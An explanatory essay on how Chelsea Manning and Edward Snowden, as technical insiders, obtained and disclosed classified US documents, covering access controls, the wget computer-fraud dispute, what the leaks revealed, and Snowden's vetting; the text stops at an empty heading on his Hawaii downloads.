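# The Manning and Snowden Disclosures and the Power of Technical Insiders

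## Who were Manning and Snowden, and what is a privileged technical insider?

Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden are Americans who gave very large archives of classified US government documents to people who published them. Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. In early 2010 she sent military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, diplomatic cables and files on prisoners at Guantánamo Bay to WikiLeaks, a website for leaked documents that Julian Assange founded in 2006. She appears in sources from the time as Bradley Manning because she did not announce her present name until August 2013. Snowden worked for private contractors at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. In 2013 he gave journalists internal documents describing the agency's surveillance programs.

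Neither Manning nor Snowden held a senior post. Manning was a 22-year-old private first class, and Snowden, at 29, had spent most of his career keeping computers running. They could not set policy or order anyone to show them a file, but they seldom needed such authority because their network accounts already gave them access to so much. Both were technical insiders, meaning people inside an organization whose technical post or network account gives them access to far more information than their own tasks require.

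### The two cases in outline

CNN's *WikiLeaks Fast Facts* (2026) and *Edward Snowden Fast Facts* (2026) give dates for the public events. The fullest records of the jobs Manning and Snowden held before the disclosures are an Army Court of Criminal Appeals opinion, which FindLaw reproduces as *United States v. Manning*, and the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee's review is hostile to Snowden throughout, and its staff interviewed neither him nor his co-workers. Its account of where he worked and when is more dependable than its judgments of his character because it rests largely on NSA and CIA records.

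- Spring 2009: Snowden, until then a CIA computer technician, moved to NSA work as a system administrator for Perot Systems, a contractor that Dell bought the same year.
- October 2009: Manning deployed to Forward Operating Base Hammer in Iraq with a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division.
- January to May 2010: Manning sent her material to WikiLeaks. The Army detained her in late May, after Adrian Lamo, a former hacker in whom she had confided, reported her.
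- July 2010 to April 2011: WikiLeaks published more than 90,000 documents on the war in Afghanistan, nearly 400,000 on Iraq, the first of about 250,000 State Department cables, and nearly 800 Guantánamo files.
- March 2012: Snowden moved to the NSA's center in Hawaii, again as an administrator for Dell. In July he began to copy documents in bulk.
- March to May 2013: Snowden took an analyst's job in Hawaii with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, and then flew to Hong Kong.
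- June 2013: Manning's court-martial opened on June 3. Two days later *The Guardian* ran the first story from Snowden's documents, and on June 9 the public learned his name. Federal prosecutors charged him with espionage and theft of government property. He flew to Moscow on June 23, and Russia granted him asylum in August.
- July and August 2013: A military judge acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy, the gravest charge, convicted her on 20 other counts and sentenced her to 35 years.
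- 2017: President Barack Obama commuted the sentence in January, and Manning left prison in May. Her conviction stands.
- 2019 and 2020: Manning spent about a year in jail for refusing to testify before a grand jury.
- 2022: Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, granted Snowden citizenship in September. Manning published a memoir in October.

Snowden has never stood trial. Fakti.bg's *Edward Snowdens lawyer* relays an interview from 2025 or later in which his Russian lawyer described the family as comfortably settled in Russia. Snowden and Manning came from different parts of the government, and Snowden knew of Manning's case before he acted. According to the House Intelligence Committee, one of his co-workers in Hawaii remembered him defending what she had done.

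The usual totals for the two leaks measure different things. Manning leaked more than 700,000 items, according to TRT World's *Chelsea Manning released from prison after seven years*, and WikiLeaks put most of them online. The committee's figure for Snowden, about 1.5 million documents, is an official estimate of what he removed from classified networks. By August 2016, news outlets had published or cited less than 0.1 percent of that number.

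### The NSA and its contractors

The NSA is part of the Department of Defense and has its headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. Its main work is signals intelligence, which means intercepting foreign telephone calls, emails and other electronic signals and turning them into reports for the government and the armed forces. It also helps defend the government's classified networks. The agency collects both content, which is the words of a call or message, and metadata, which is data about a communication, such as who called whom, when and for how long. Metadata can also be revealing, for example when it shows that someone called a clinic, a lawyer and a newspaper.

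The government generally has to follow the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, when it wiretaps someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The act created the FISA Court, whose judges hear the government's surveillance requests in secret and usually without an opposing side. *The Guardian*'s first Snowden story reported an order from this court that required the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA the call records of millions of Americans.

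Snowden worked in NSA buildings and on NSA networks, but his employers were Dell and then Booz Allen, never the NSA itself. The agency had shrunk during the 1990s, and in 2001 it handed much of its routine computing to private companies under a contract called Groundbreaker. The September 11 attacks then brought a surge of new work, and contractors could supply technicians faster than the civil service could hire them.

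Snowden's career illustrates how that market worked. Perot Systems sponsored him on March 25, 2009, while he was still on the CIA's payroll, and the NSA approved his access by April 7 because he already held a clearance that the agency could look up. Pay was another incentive to move to contracting. As a new CIA technician in 2006, he had complained to a senior executive about how his colleagues' pay compared with that of contractors who did similar work. In 2012, the NSA's hacking unit offered him a government post at around $70,000 a year. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he thought he deserved a grade that paid nearly $120,000, and a few months later he joined Booz Allen instead.

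### Clearance, need to know and technical reach

The US government classifies information by the damage its release could do. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out three levels. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". Some of the most sensitive material is also held in compartments, and access to these requires further approval.

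Under the order, a person may read classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. Most of the order took effect in June 2010, a month after Manning's arrest, but the order it replaced had set the same conditions.

A clearance is an agency's judgment, made after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to be trusted with secrets up to a given level. That judgment can become outdated. When NSA security staff looked Snowden up in the intelligence community's shared clearance database in March 2009, they saw nothing against him. About three weeks later, the database gained an entry that led the CIA to refuse him access in 2010. A routine reinvestigation in 2011 also found nothing, but the investigators had not verified his CIA employment or spoken to his supervisor there.

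Obama's order defines need to know as an official determination that someone "requires access to specific classified information" to carry out a government function. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not entitle anyone to read every Top Secret file. A cleared officer who looks up a colleague's operation out of curiosity has broken the rule, even if the officer is trustworthy.

Technical reach is what a person's account can open. It depends on the permissions engineers set on a network, which may match the need to know closely, loosely or hardly at all. With paper files, the gap between access and need to know tended to be small, because a custodian could ask why a visitor wanted a folder. Database software only checks whether the account has permission, then returns the document. If engineers set permissions mainly by clearance, users have to apply the need-to-know rule to themselves.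 To get her account, Manning signed a policy promising to use the network only for authorized purposes, protect classified information and install no unauthorized software, and that promise was the main barrier protecting much of what she later copied.

### Three networks, and the sharing that followed September 2001

Manning's archives came from SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, which is the government's shared network for information classified up to Secret. It works much like the public internet, with websites, search engines and email, but only cleared users can access it. Snowden's archives came from two other classified networks, the NSA's internal network, NSANet, and the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), which is the intelligence community's shared Top Secret network.

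Manning was cleared for more sensitive material than she leaked. According to the appeals court's opinion on FindLaw, the Army had also cleared her for compartmented intelligence before she deployed. The war logs and cables were on the lower-classification network, which far more people could read.

That population had grown because of September 11. Inquiries into the attacks found that agencies had held pieces of the warning without sharing them, and the government responded by connecting databases it had kept apart. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Manning had exploited sharing tools from this period, which were meant to get intelligence reporting to people on the front lines. A former State Department official told the newspaper about a system that let embassies read one another's cables even when they had not been on the original distribution list. A link to SIPRNet gave military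 users access to the same cables. Obama's order also told agencies to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who met the three conditions.

To an analyst, such broad access looked ordinary. In *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry*, which she gave the military court when she pleaded guilty to some of the charges, Manning (2013) wrote that she had "unlimited access" to the two databases of reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. Thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors used these databases, which held millions of records. She wrote that she looked "anywhere and everywhere" for information on an assignment because the Army expected that of an all-source analyst, whose job is to combine every kind of reporting. This is a defendant's own account, but the appeals court also described her as having access to vast amounts of material across the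 whole range of intelligence.

Manning's work shows how quickly an analyst's technical access can exceed her need to know. At Fort Drum, New York, she used reports from Afghanistan because her brigade expected to go there. When the Army sent the brigade to eastern Baghdad instead, she replaced the Afghan reports in her unit's tracking tool with Iraqi ones. She then had little reason to read about Afghanistan, but she could still use the Afghan database. The gap was plainer with the diplomatic cables. In January 2010 she searched for and found a cable from the US embassy in Reykjavik about a dispute between Iceland, Britain and the Netherlands, a subject in which WikiLeaks had shown interest. An analyst of the fighting around Baghdad had no obvious need for it.

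Experts drew different lessons at the time. Jeffrey Addicott, a former military lawyer, told The Washington Times that the government would have to be "much more stingy" about access to such databases. Paul Wormeli, who ran an industry group that promoted information sharing, feared a chilling effect and blamed poor control of users' rights instead. He argued that mass copying from a sensitive database should be among the most tightly limited rights on any network, and that a person's role should determine their rights. Wormeli's distinction between access and copying seems more useful, because an analyst may need to search a very large collection to find one relevant report, but can do so without the right to copy the whole collection.

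### Privileged access

Privileged access means rights on a computer system beyond those an ordinary user needs, such as the right to read other users' files or change settings. A system administrator installs, configures and maintains computers and networks, and holds privileged access to do so. An administrator who moves files when a server fills up, repairs a broken account or installs updates usually needs control over material that the administrator has no reason to read.

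Manning was not an administrator and had only an ordinary account. Wormeli complained that this had been enough to download what she did, which he said should have required "a very high level of privileged access." One of her convictions was for exceeding her authorized access to a computer, although her account was allowed to open the State Department database. The appeals court upheld that conviction because she had fetched the cables with an unauthorized download program that bypassed the database's normal entry page. The judges wrote that the case would have presented a different issue if she had clicked through to the cables one at a time.

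Snowden did have privileged access during his years with Dell. Part of his job in Hawaii was to move large numbers of files between internal servers for other employees, so he had a legitimate reason to handle documents in bulk but little reason to read them. He could also change how the machines ran. In June 2012, an update he installed crashed a group of servers, and several NSA sites lost network access. The House Intelligence Committee found that he later used his administrator's rights to search other employees' personal network drives, which an ordinary user could not have done.

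Even so, an administrator's account did not give access to everything. According to the committee, Snowden asked several colleagues for their login credentials to reach information he could not open himself. His last post, at Booz Allen, was as an analyst in an NSA center that helped defend military networks against foreign hackers, including those of Russia and China. Although he was no longer an administrator, the new job gave him access to more documents on the NSA's networks than he had had before, and he removed many of them before he left for Hong Kong.

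## How did Manning copy the archives, and what did they expose?

Manning began copying as part of her ordinary work. The fullest account of how she did it is her 34-page court statement of February 2013. She had reason to present her motives favorably, but she had to admit each act in detail and knew that forensic examiners had already searched her computers. The appeals court opinion on FindLaw gives much the same sequence of events, with some differences over dates and her intentions.

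### From the war databases to a memory card

Manning started with the short incident reports, called significant activity reports, that soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan filed whenever a patrol came under fire, found a bomb or killed someone. Officers passed each report up the chain of command, corrected it, and usually finished it within two days. The final version went into the Combined Information Data Network Exchange, or CIDNE, which had one database for each war. Analysts used the reports to map attacks and look for patterns.

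The network at her base was slow and the laptops often crashed, so the Army had trained her to back up her work on paper, on a second computer, on a shared drive and on rewritable CDs. At first she saved only reports from her brigade's own area. In late December 2009 she decided it would be simpler to save all of them. She could export a month of reports at a time while she did other tasks, and each database took her about a week. She compressed the files with WinRAR, a free program she had carried over from an unclassified computer, so that both databases fit on one disc. She labeled the disc and left it in the open in the conference room of the secure facility where she worked.

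Manning said that at this stage she wanted only a backup, for herself and for colleagues who lost their connection. But the appeals court judges wrote that during this period she had searched government databases for material WikiLeaks was asking for. Her explanation is plausible for the Iraq reports but weaker for the Afghan ones, which were of little use to a brigade in Baghdad.

On January 8, 2010, Manning put the disc in the cargo pocket of her uniform and walked out at the end of her shift. She copied its contents to her own laptop in her living quarters and returned the disc to the conference room when she next came to work. Later she moved the files to her digital camera's memory card, which she took to the United States when she went on leave on January 23. SIPRNet is separated from the public internet by what engineers call an air gap. This makes it hard for an outsider to hack in,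 but an insider with a working disc drive can still copy files and carry them out.

Manning tried newspapers first. A *Washington Post* reporter spoke to her for about five minutes, but she thought the reporter did not take her seriously. She left a message on a *New York Times* answering machine and heard nothing back. A blizzard kept her from visiting the offices of Politico. On February 3, while still on leave in Maryland, she uploaded the reports to WikiLeaks using Tor, a system that passes internet traffic through a chain of other computers to hide its origin. In a covering note, she told WikiLeaks that the reports contained nothing that would identify sources, but reporters discovered that this was wrong once the Afghan files were public.

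### The cables, the Guantánamo files and wget

The State Department's cables were in a different SIPRNet database, Net-Centric Diplomacy. According to Courthouse News, the department's former chief technology officer, Charlie Wisecarver, testified at trial that the database grew out of a Defense Department program, begun in 2003, to give soldiers more of what diplomats knew. About 20,000 State Department employees could read the cables, and defense lawyers put the total across the government at a million or more. Diplomats marked a cable "SIPDIS" if it was suitable for this wide distribution and used other captions, such as "NODIS" for no distribution, to restrict the most sensitive ones.

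Manning got access through a link that her superior, Captain Steven Lim, emailed to the brigade's analysts. Lim testified that headquarters had told him to pass it along and that he thought his analysts needed a bigger picture. The link required no password, according to *Overview of the 18 USC 1030(a)(1) offenses* by the journalist Alexa O'Brien (2012). O'Brien transcribed the hearings herself because the court did not publish its filings and rulings as the case went on.

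In mid-February Manning saved a single cable from Reykjavik and sent it to WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks published it within hours, so she concluded that the war reports must have arrived too. She also copied a video of a helicopter attack in Baghdad that other analysts had found on the shared drive and argued about.

The Guantánamo files and the rest of the cables each had their own link, so an analyst would normally have to find, open and save them one at a time on the database's web page. Wget is a free program that automatically downloads each document on a list of links. Manning downloaded wget on an unclassified laptop and used a disc to move it to her own documents folder on a SIPRNet workstation. On March 7 she used it to fetch about 700 assessments of Guantánamo prisoners. From March 28 to April 9 she ran it in the background during her shifts to collect the cables. She burned them to a disc,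 took the disc to her quarters and uploaded the contents to an online folder that WikiLeaks had set aside for her.

| Material | How Manning copied it | When she sent it | When WikiLeaks published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Afghanistan reports | Database export, December 2009 to January 2010 | February 3, 2010 | Afghanistan: July 25, 2010; Iraq: October 22, 2010 |
| Reykjavik cable | Saved singly, February 15, 2010 | Mid-February 2010 | Mid-February 2010 |
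| Baghdad helicopter video | Copied from a shared drive, February 15, 2010 | About February 21, 2010 | April 5, 2010 |
| Guantánamo assessments | Wget, March 7, 2010 | March 8, 2010 | From April 25, 2011 |
| State Department cables | Wget, March 28 to April 9, 2010 | April 10, 2010 | From November 28, 2010; in full on September 2, 2011 |

The appeals court wrote that a corrupted file stopped Manning from uploading all the cables. Manning said that only a later batch, from March and April 2010, was corrupt. Her account fits the published collection better, because the collection runs to the end of February 2010, where she said her first download ended.

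Manning did not need administrator rights for any of this. With her ordinary account, she could open the databases, export reports in bulk, write to discs at her workstation, and run wget from a personal folder. Gerald Mundy, a State Department official who had analyzed the department's firewall logs, stated that there was no evidence she had used any tool to defeat the firewall, Courthouse News reported. The same day, forensic analyst David Shaver said he had found more than 149,000 connections to the server in a single day. When the judge asked whether a person could make that many without software, he replied, "Maybe if they were really dedicated, ma'am." The traffic had left an obvious trace, but nobody stopped her while she was copying.

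The story that Manning smuggled out the war reports on a CD labeled "Lady Gaga" is the best-known detail of her method, but one of the less certain. *Obfuscated democracy?* (Garnett and Hughes, 2019) repeats the story, which comes from her later online chats with Adrian Lamo. When Lamo asked whether that was how she got the cables out, she answered "perhaps", then described bringing in a music disc, erasing it and writing files over it. Her court statement doesn't mention disguising a disc, and instead describes properly labeled discs in a workplace where she had no need to hide them.

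### Did running wget exceed authorized access?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to use a computer without authorization or to "exceed authorized access." Manning had admitted giving classified cables to WikiLeaks, and nobody disputed that this was an offense. The argument was over whether the way she got them was also a computer crime. She faced two charges under the act, one for the Reykjavik cable and one for more than 75 of the cables she collected with wget.

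The prosecutors first argued that Manning had exceeded her authorized access because she used SIPRNet to leak, while Army policy allowed her to use it only for official business. Her lawyers replied that Congress had written the act to target hackers and that she had not hacked anything. In June 2012 the military judge, Colonel Denise Lind, largely agreed with the defense on the law. She ruled that a person exceeds authorized access only by violating a restriction on access to information, not a restriction on its use.

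The prosecutors then relied on wget. They argued that Army rules prohibited unauthorized software, so Manning had obtained the cables by a method she was not permitted to use. In the *Defense Reply to Government Response to Renewed Defense Motion to Dismiss* (2012), her lawyers called this theory "a red herring". They also said that the Army had approved wget for its own servers, though not for individual users, and witnesses had testified that other soldiers in the facility ran their own programs and played pirated films on classified machines.

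Her lawyers could not show how common this was because most of the computers were gone. The brigade had 181 hard drives, and the government told the court that it had preserved only those with a user profile for Manning. It identified 14 other drives from the facility. According to O'Brien, two of those no longer worked, seven were blank and one was partly blank. O'Brien also reported that the government apparently could not find Manning's copy of the network policy, although the courts accepted that Manning had agreed to it.

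Lind convicted Manning on the wget charge, ruling that limits on access "can include the manner of access", as quoted in The Dissenter's *US Supreme Court Decision Limits How Prosecutors May Use Anti-Hacking Law*. O'Brien's *Transcript* of the plea hearing records that, for the charge over the Reykjavik cable, Manning's lawyer replaced the words "knowingly exceeded authorized access" with "knowingly accessed". Her conviction on that charge was only for the lesser offense she had admitted. Both charges involved the same person, account and database, and the clearest difference was the program she used to fetch the documents.

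The Army Court of Criminal Appeals upheld the wget conviction in 2018, relying on the word "so" in the act, which says people exceed their access if they obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain". The judges took "so" to mean "in that manner". On their reading, Manning could be entitled to read a cable and still commit a crime by the way she fetched it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had told the court that breaking a written rule about software, of the kind employers routinely impose, should not be a federal crime.

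Three years later the Supreme Court interpreted the same word in a case about a police sergeant who took money to look up a license plate. He had permission to use the database, but only for police work. In *Van Buren v. United States*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett (2021) wrote for a 6–3 majority that he had not violated the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the majority took "so" to mean "by using a computer that one has permission to use". Under this reading, a person may violate the act by opening a folder that is off limits, but not by opening a permitted folder for a bad reason.

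The Dissenter, which is sympathetic to leakers, argued that prosecutors would now probably fail to convict Manning of computer fraud. Steptoe's *To understand the CFAA* was more cautious. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether a written policy can put information off limits or only a technical barrier can. Steptoe's lawyers thought a site's owner might still be able to allow ordinary browsing but forbid automated copying of the same pages. This is close to what the Army judges said about wget.

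The Dissenter has the better argument on the text of the statute. The government told the Supreme Court that "so" covers limits on the manner or circumstances of access. The majority rejected that reading, which is very close to the one the Army judges had adopted. The point matters less for Manning herself, because the appeals court said that her conviction on this charge would stand under military law even if the computer-fraud theory failed.

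### What the archives contained

Manning gave WikiLeaks nothing classified above Secret. O'Brien (2011), in *Witness*, found from the charge sheets that some of the material, including the helicopter video, was not classified at all. In contrast, the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked in 1971, included more than 1,000 Top Secret documents, according to Garnett and Hughes. Manning's archives were remarkable for their size and for the amount of routine detail they held on two wars and one foreign service.

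On April 5, 2010, WikiLeaks released "Collateral Murder", a video recorded from a US Apache helicopter in Baghdad on July 12, 2007. The crew fired on a group of men in the street, including two Reuters employees, killing one, Namir Noor-Eldeen, and wounding the other, Saeed Chmagh. They then fired on a van whose driver had stopped to help Chmagh, killing both men and injuring two children inside. Reuters had requested the video under the Freedom of Information Act, but the military replied that it could not say when it would consider the request and that the footage might no longer exist. Manning found the video on a drive that everyone in her section could open.

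An Army investigation in 2007 had cleared the crew, and soldiers who reached the scene reported finding a rocket-propelled grenade launcher and rifles near the bodies. Critics said WikiLeaks had downplayed those weapons in the video's title and editing. The weapons are much more relevant to the first attack than to the second, because the people in the van were collecting a wounded man. The appeals court said the video revealed sensitive details such as the helicopter's speed, altitude and use of lasers, but Lind convicted Manning over the video only of the lesser offense Manning had admitted, not of violating the Espionage Act.

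WikiLeaks published most of the Afghan reports on July 25, 2010, after giving *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and the German magazine *Der Spiegel* several weeks to study them. The usual figure of about 91,000 reports is for the whole collection, including about 15,000 that WikiLeaks held back because it considered them more likely to endanger people.

*The Guardian* counted 144 incidents in which coalition forces had killed or wounded civilians, leaving 195 dead. Many of these incidents were shootings, at checkpoints and on roads, that the press had not covered. Reporters also found accounts of Task Force 373, a special operations unit that hunted people on a kill-or-capture list. In June 2007, the unit's rockets killed seven children at a religious school. Other reports contained claims that officers in Pakistan's intelligence service were helping the Taliban, although many of these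 claims came from single informants and no one had verified them. President Obama said that the documents raised no issue not already in the public debate on Afghanistan. He was largely right about the broad themes, but many of the individual incidents were new.

On October 22, 2010, WikiLeaks published 391,832 U.S. military reports from the Iraq war, covering 2004 to 2009. Soldiers had recorded about 109,000 violent deaths in them and classed some 66,000 of the dead as civilians. Iraq Body Count, a British-based project that tallied deaths mainly from press reports, compared the military's files with its own count and estimated that they included about 15,000 civilian deaths it had missed. American officials had often declined to discuss civilian totals, but the files showed that the military had been recording civilian deaths day by day. These records were incomplete, since troops did not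 report every death and sometimes listed civilians as enemies.

The reports also revealed a June 2004 order known as Frago 242, short for "fragmentary order", which is a change to an existing order. Commanders instructed troops to make an initial report if they learned that Iraqis had abused other Iraqis, but not to investigate further unless coalition forces had taken part or headquarters told them to. Soldiers then filed hundreds of reports of Iraqi police and troops beating, burning and whipping prisoners, and many ended with a note that no further investigation was necessary. The order explains why the Army collected extensive evidence of torture by its ally while telling troops not to pursue it. Another report, from February 2007, describes how a helicopter crew killed two men who were trying to surrender, after a military lawyer advised the crew that people could not surrender to an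 aircraft.

On November 28, 2010, WikiLeaks and five newspapers and magazines began publishing from a collection of 251,287 State Department cables. Just over half were unclassified and about 15,600 were Secret, though Manning remembered the "vast majority" as unclassified.

- In July 2009, a directive sent out under Secretary of State Hillary Clinton's name asked diplomats to collect passwords, credit card numbers and biometric data on United Nations officials. Intelligence officers had drawn up the list, but the request blurred the line between diplomacy and spying.
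- In January 2010, Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, assured General David Petraeus that his government would keep claiming American airstrikes in Yemen as its own. Both governments had been misleading the public about who was dropping the bombs.
- Several Arab leaders privately pressed Washington to act against Iran's nuclear program. A Saudi ambassador recalled his king urging the Americans to "cut off the head of the snake".

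Manning expected the cables to embarrass officials more than damage the country, but wrote that they were the only documents she released without being certain they were harmless. She judged the cables by their SIPDIS caption, which showed that diplomats had considered them fit for a wide official audience, though only of people with clearances. Foreign politicians and activists who spoke frankly to an embassy had not agreed to be quoted in public, even if many American soldiers could read the cables.

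WikiLeaks began releasing the Guantánamo files on April 25, 2011. They covered nearly all of the 779 men and boys the military had held at the prison, and set out what the authorities believed about each prisoner and how dangerous they thought he was. The prisoners included an 89-year-old Afghan with dementia and a 14-year-old boy whom an armed group had kidnapped. McClatchy's reporters found that just eight prisoners had supplied evidence against 255 others, and interrogators doubted the truthfulness of some of the eight. Manning told the court that the assessments contained no names of sources, but they did name prisoners who had informed on others.

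### Redaction, and how the full cables came out

WikiLeaks changed its practice with nearly every release. It held back the 15,000 Afghan reports but removed few names from those it published. The White House had asked *New York Times* reporters to pass on a request that WikiLeaks remove information that could endanger people. O'Brien recounts that *The Times* then searched a sample and found names or other identifying details of dozens of Afghan informants and others who had cooperated with NATO. A year later, the Pentagon knew of no Afghan who had been harmed as a result. Manning's assurance in her covering note may have encouraged the carelessness, but WikiLeaks had almost six months to check it.

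WikiLeaks redacted the Iraq reports far more heavily, using software to remove names wholesale. For the cables, it relied on its media partners to make the redactions. They selected cables to publish in small batches, deleted the names of people they thought were at risk, and sent their deletions to WikiLeaks, which posted the same versions. This was slow, and after several months most of the cables remained unpublished.

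The system failed because a password was published. In 2010 Assange had given David Leigh, a *Guardian* journalist, access to an encrypted file containing all the cables, along with the password that opened it. Leigh and his colleague Luke Harding printed the password in a book about WikiLeaks in February 2011. Leigh said Assange had told him the arrangement was temporary, and he assumed the password no longer worked. Meanwhile, supporters sharing a bundle of WikiLeaks data had spread a copy of the encrypted file across the internet. For some months, few people realized that both the file and its password were public.

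In late August 2011, the German weekly *Der Freitag* reported that the file and its password could be found online, without publishing either. Others soon found both, and on September 1 the website Cryptome posted the unredacted cables. WikiLeaks published the entire collection in searchable form the next day. Its five original media partners jointly condemned the decision. Assange argued that hostile governments could already read the cables, so the people named in them needed to be able to find out too. His argument had some merit by September 2, but a searchable website still made the names far easier to find. *The Guardian* and WikiLeaks blamed each other, and both were at fault. A *Guardian* journalist published the password without checking that it no longer worked, and WikiLeaks lost control of a file that the password still opened.

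### Lamo, the court-martial and the Assange case

The Army removed Manning from the secure facility on May 8, 2010, because of an altercation. It did not catch her through its network. Around May 13 she downloaded about 74,000 military email addresses from an unclassified system, days after WikiLeaks asked the public for such addresses. Investigators later found the deleted list on her laptop but found no sign that she had sent it.

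A week later she began an encrypted online chat with Lamo, whom she did not know. She told him that she had been moving data out of classified networks to Assange, and that it had been easy because people carried discs in and out all the time. "The culture fed opportunities," she wrote. When he asked why she had not sold the material to Russia or China, she answered that it belonged to the public. Lamo reported her on May 25, bringing to light the most serious known leak from SIPRNet, and the Army had her in custody within days.

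Manning's pretrial detention lasted three years. Lind later found that officials at a Marine Corps jail had kept Manning under suicide-watch and injury-prevention rules against the advice of mental health staff. Lind took 112 days off Manning's sentence for this and for limits on her exercise, but rejected claims that the treatment amounted to solitary confinement and that officials had meant it as punishment.

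In February 2013 Manning offered guilty pleas to ten charges, nine of them in reduced form. Prosecutors went ahead with the rest, including aiding the enemy, which carried a possible life sentence. They argued that her training had taught her that enemies read what appears on the internet, so by giving intelligence to WikiLeaks she knowingly gave it to them. They did not allege that she had dealt with al-Qaeda. A conviction based on that argument would have put almost anyone in uniform who leaked military information to a news website at risk of the same charge.

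On July 30, 2013, the military judge, Denise Lind, acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy. She also acquitted her of leaking a video of a 2009 airstrike in Afghanistan as early as November 2009. That charge implied that Manning had begun leaking within weeks of reaching Iraq. Lind convicted her on 20 counts, including six under the Espionage Act. Manning faced up to 90 years in prison. Prosecutors asked for 60, and on August 21 Lind sentenced her to 35.

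Obama commuted the sentence on January 17, 2017, to the time Manning had served plus 120 days. This shortened the punishment but did not pardon her, so her appeal continued. In May 2018 the appeals court affirmed almost everything, but found that prosecutors had not proved the stolen email list was worth more than $1,000.

By then the Justice Department had turned its attention to Assange, who had been living in Ecuador's embassy in London since 2012. In March 2019 Manning refused to answer questions before a federal grand jury in Virginia that was investigating WikiLeaks. She said she objected to the secrecy of grand juries and had already told the court-martial what she knew. A judge jailed her for contempt on March 8. She was released in May when that grand jury ended, but went back to jail a week later for refusing to testify before the next one. On March 12, 2020, a judge released her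 but left her owing $256,000 in fines.

British police arrested Assange on April 11, 2019, after Ecuador withdrew its protection. In the first American charge against him, prosecutors alleged that in March 2010 he had agreed to help Manning crack a password so that she could log on to SIPRNet under another username. The Army appeals court had also found that she asked him for help in getting around the network's security to browse it anonymously. The Dissenter correctly objected that Manning needed no help to reach any database, but this does not answer the allegation, because another username could have hidden who was doing the copying. Prosecutors did not claim that the attempt to crack the password had succeeded.

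A month later prosecutors added 17 charges under the Espionage Act, including some for publishing documents that named informants. Press-freedom groups that had said little about the password charge objected to the new ones because journalists also seek out and publish secret material. Assange fought extradition from a London prison for five years. On June 26, 2024, in a US court on the Pacific island of Saipan, he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defense information. The judge sentenced him to the 62 months he had already spent in prison, and he flew home to Australia. Because he pleaded guilty, no American appeals court ruled on whether the Espionage Act can apply to a publisher of leaked documents as it had to Manning.

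## How did Snowden copy the NSA's documents?

Snowden used some of the same software as Manning, but he also had an administrator's rights and a job that involved moving files in bulk. The fullest public account of his method is the House Intelligence Committee's 2016 review, though much of its evidence is indirect. The committee's staff avoided possible witnesses, including Snowden, so that they wouldn't interfere with a future trial. They learned what his co-workers remembered from intelligence officials who had read reports of the co-workers' interviews. Before the review came out that December, government censors blacked out large parts of it, including most of the passage on how he got files off the network.

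When the House Intelligence Committee released the review, its Republican chairman, Devin Nunes, and its senior Democrat, Adam Schiff, both endorsed the conclusions, so party politics does not explain the hostile tone. But they were also describing a failure at an agency their committee was supposed to oversee.

### From a reception desk to the CIA

Snowden grew up in Maryland, left high school in his second year and took classes at a community college. He joined the Army Reserve as a special forces recruit but left after five months, in September 2004, without finishing his training. He later said he had broken both legs. An NSA security official told the committee that he'd had shin splints, and the committee counted his claim among his lies. The committee conceded in a footnote that untreated shin splints can turn into stress fractures.

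In February 2005 a language research center at the University of Maryland sponsored Snowden for a Top Secret clearance. He worked at its reception desk as a security specialist for four months. The clearance let him move straight into classified computing. BAE Systems, a defense contractor, hired him as a system administrator on a CIA contract, and in August 2006 the CIA hired him directly.

Snowden's CIA job was an entry-level post installing and maintaining communications equipment. In March 2007 the agency sent him to Europe. The location is redacted in the committee's report, but press accounts place him in Geneva. His supervisor there called him energetic and experienced with Microsoft systems, but complained that he took advice badly and ignored the chain of command. The supervisor recorded six counseling sessions in about six months.

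The committee and Snowden both describe him altering the CIA's performance review software during this period, but they differ on whether he had permission. According to the committee, he tampered with the software by manipulating the font in connection with his own review, and the head of the agency's technical officers in Europe called him in. Snowden told *The New York Times* in October 2013 that he had found a security flaw in the software, that his immediate boss had let him demonstrate it with harmless code, and that a more senior manager had then put a critical comment in his file.

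In September 2008 Snowden asked to leave Europe early. The CIA refused, but he flew home anyway for his and his fiancée's medical appointments. His supervisors recommended that he not return. The agency gave him a post near Washington, and by March 2009 he was applying to Perot Systems.

### The warnings the NSA missed

The NSA looked Snowden up in Scattered Castles, the shared clearance database, on March 31, 2009, and approved him a week later. He resigned from the CIA on April 16, and the CIA's security office added the adverse entry to his record on April 20.

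The NSA had therefore approved him 13 days before the database showed any complaints about him, and nothing prompted it to check again. The committee noted that engineers had since fixed the database's alerting function, which suggests that the NSA should have received an alert but did not. It also admitted that it could not tell whether the NSA would have treated him differently if it had. The complaints that are public concern insubordination, and may not have been enough to keep out a skilled technician when agencies were short of them.

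The entry did block him in September 2010, when Dell tried to move him to computer support at the CIA. Dell put him on leave for three months, then found him a technical sales job that required no clearance, although it also supported a CIA contract. When Dell returned him to NSA work in early 2012, it therefore knew that the CIA had turned him away.

The periodic reinvestigation that clearance holders undergo was a second chance to catch the problem. A contractor for the Office of Personnel Management completed Snowden's in May 2011. The investigators did not contact his CIA supervisor, and they accepted his account of a past security violation without checking it. Their only character references were his mother and his girlfriend, both of whom he had listed. In August 2013, after the disclosures, the government's senior counterintelligence office reviewed the file and judged the investigation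 incomplete.

Snowden also took two polygraph tests before he left for Hawaii. The first was inconclusive and he passed the second, and NSA security learned nothing new about him from either. By then he had gone through several layers of vetting, but the later ones relied heavily on the earlier ones having worked.

### Bulk downloading in Hawaii

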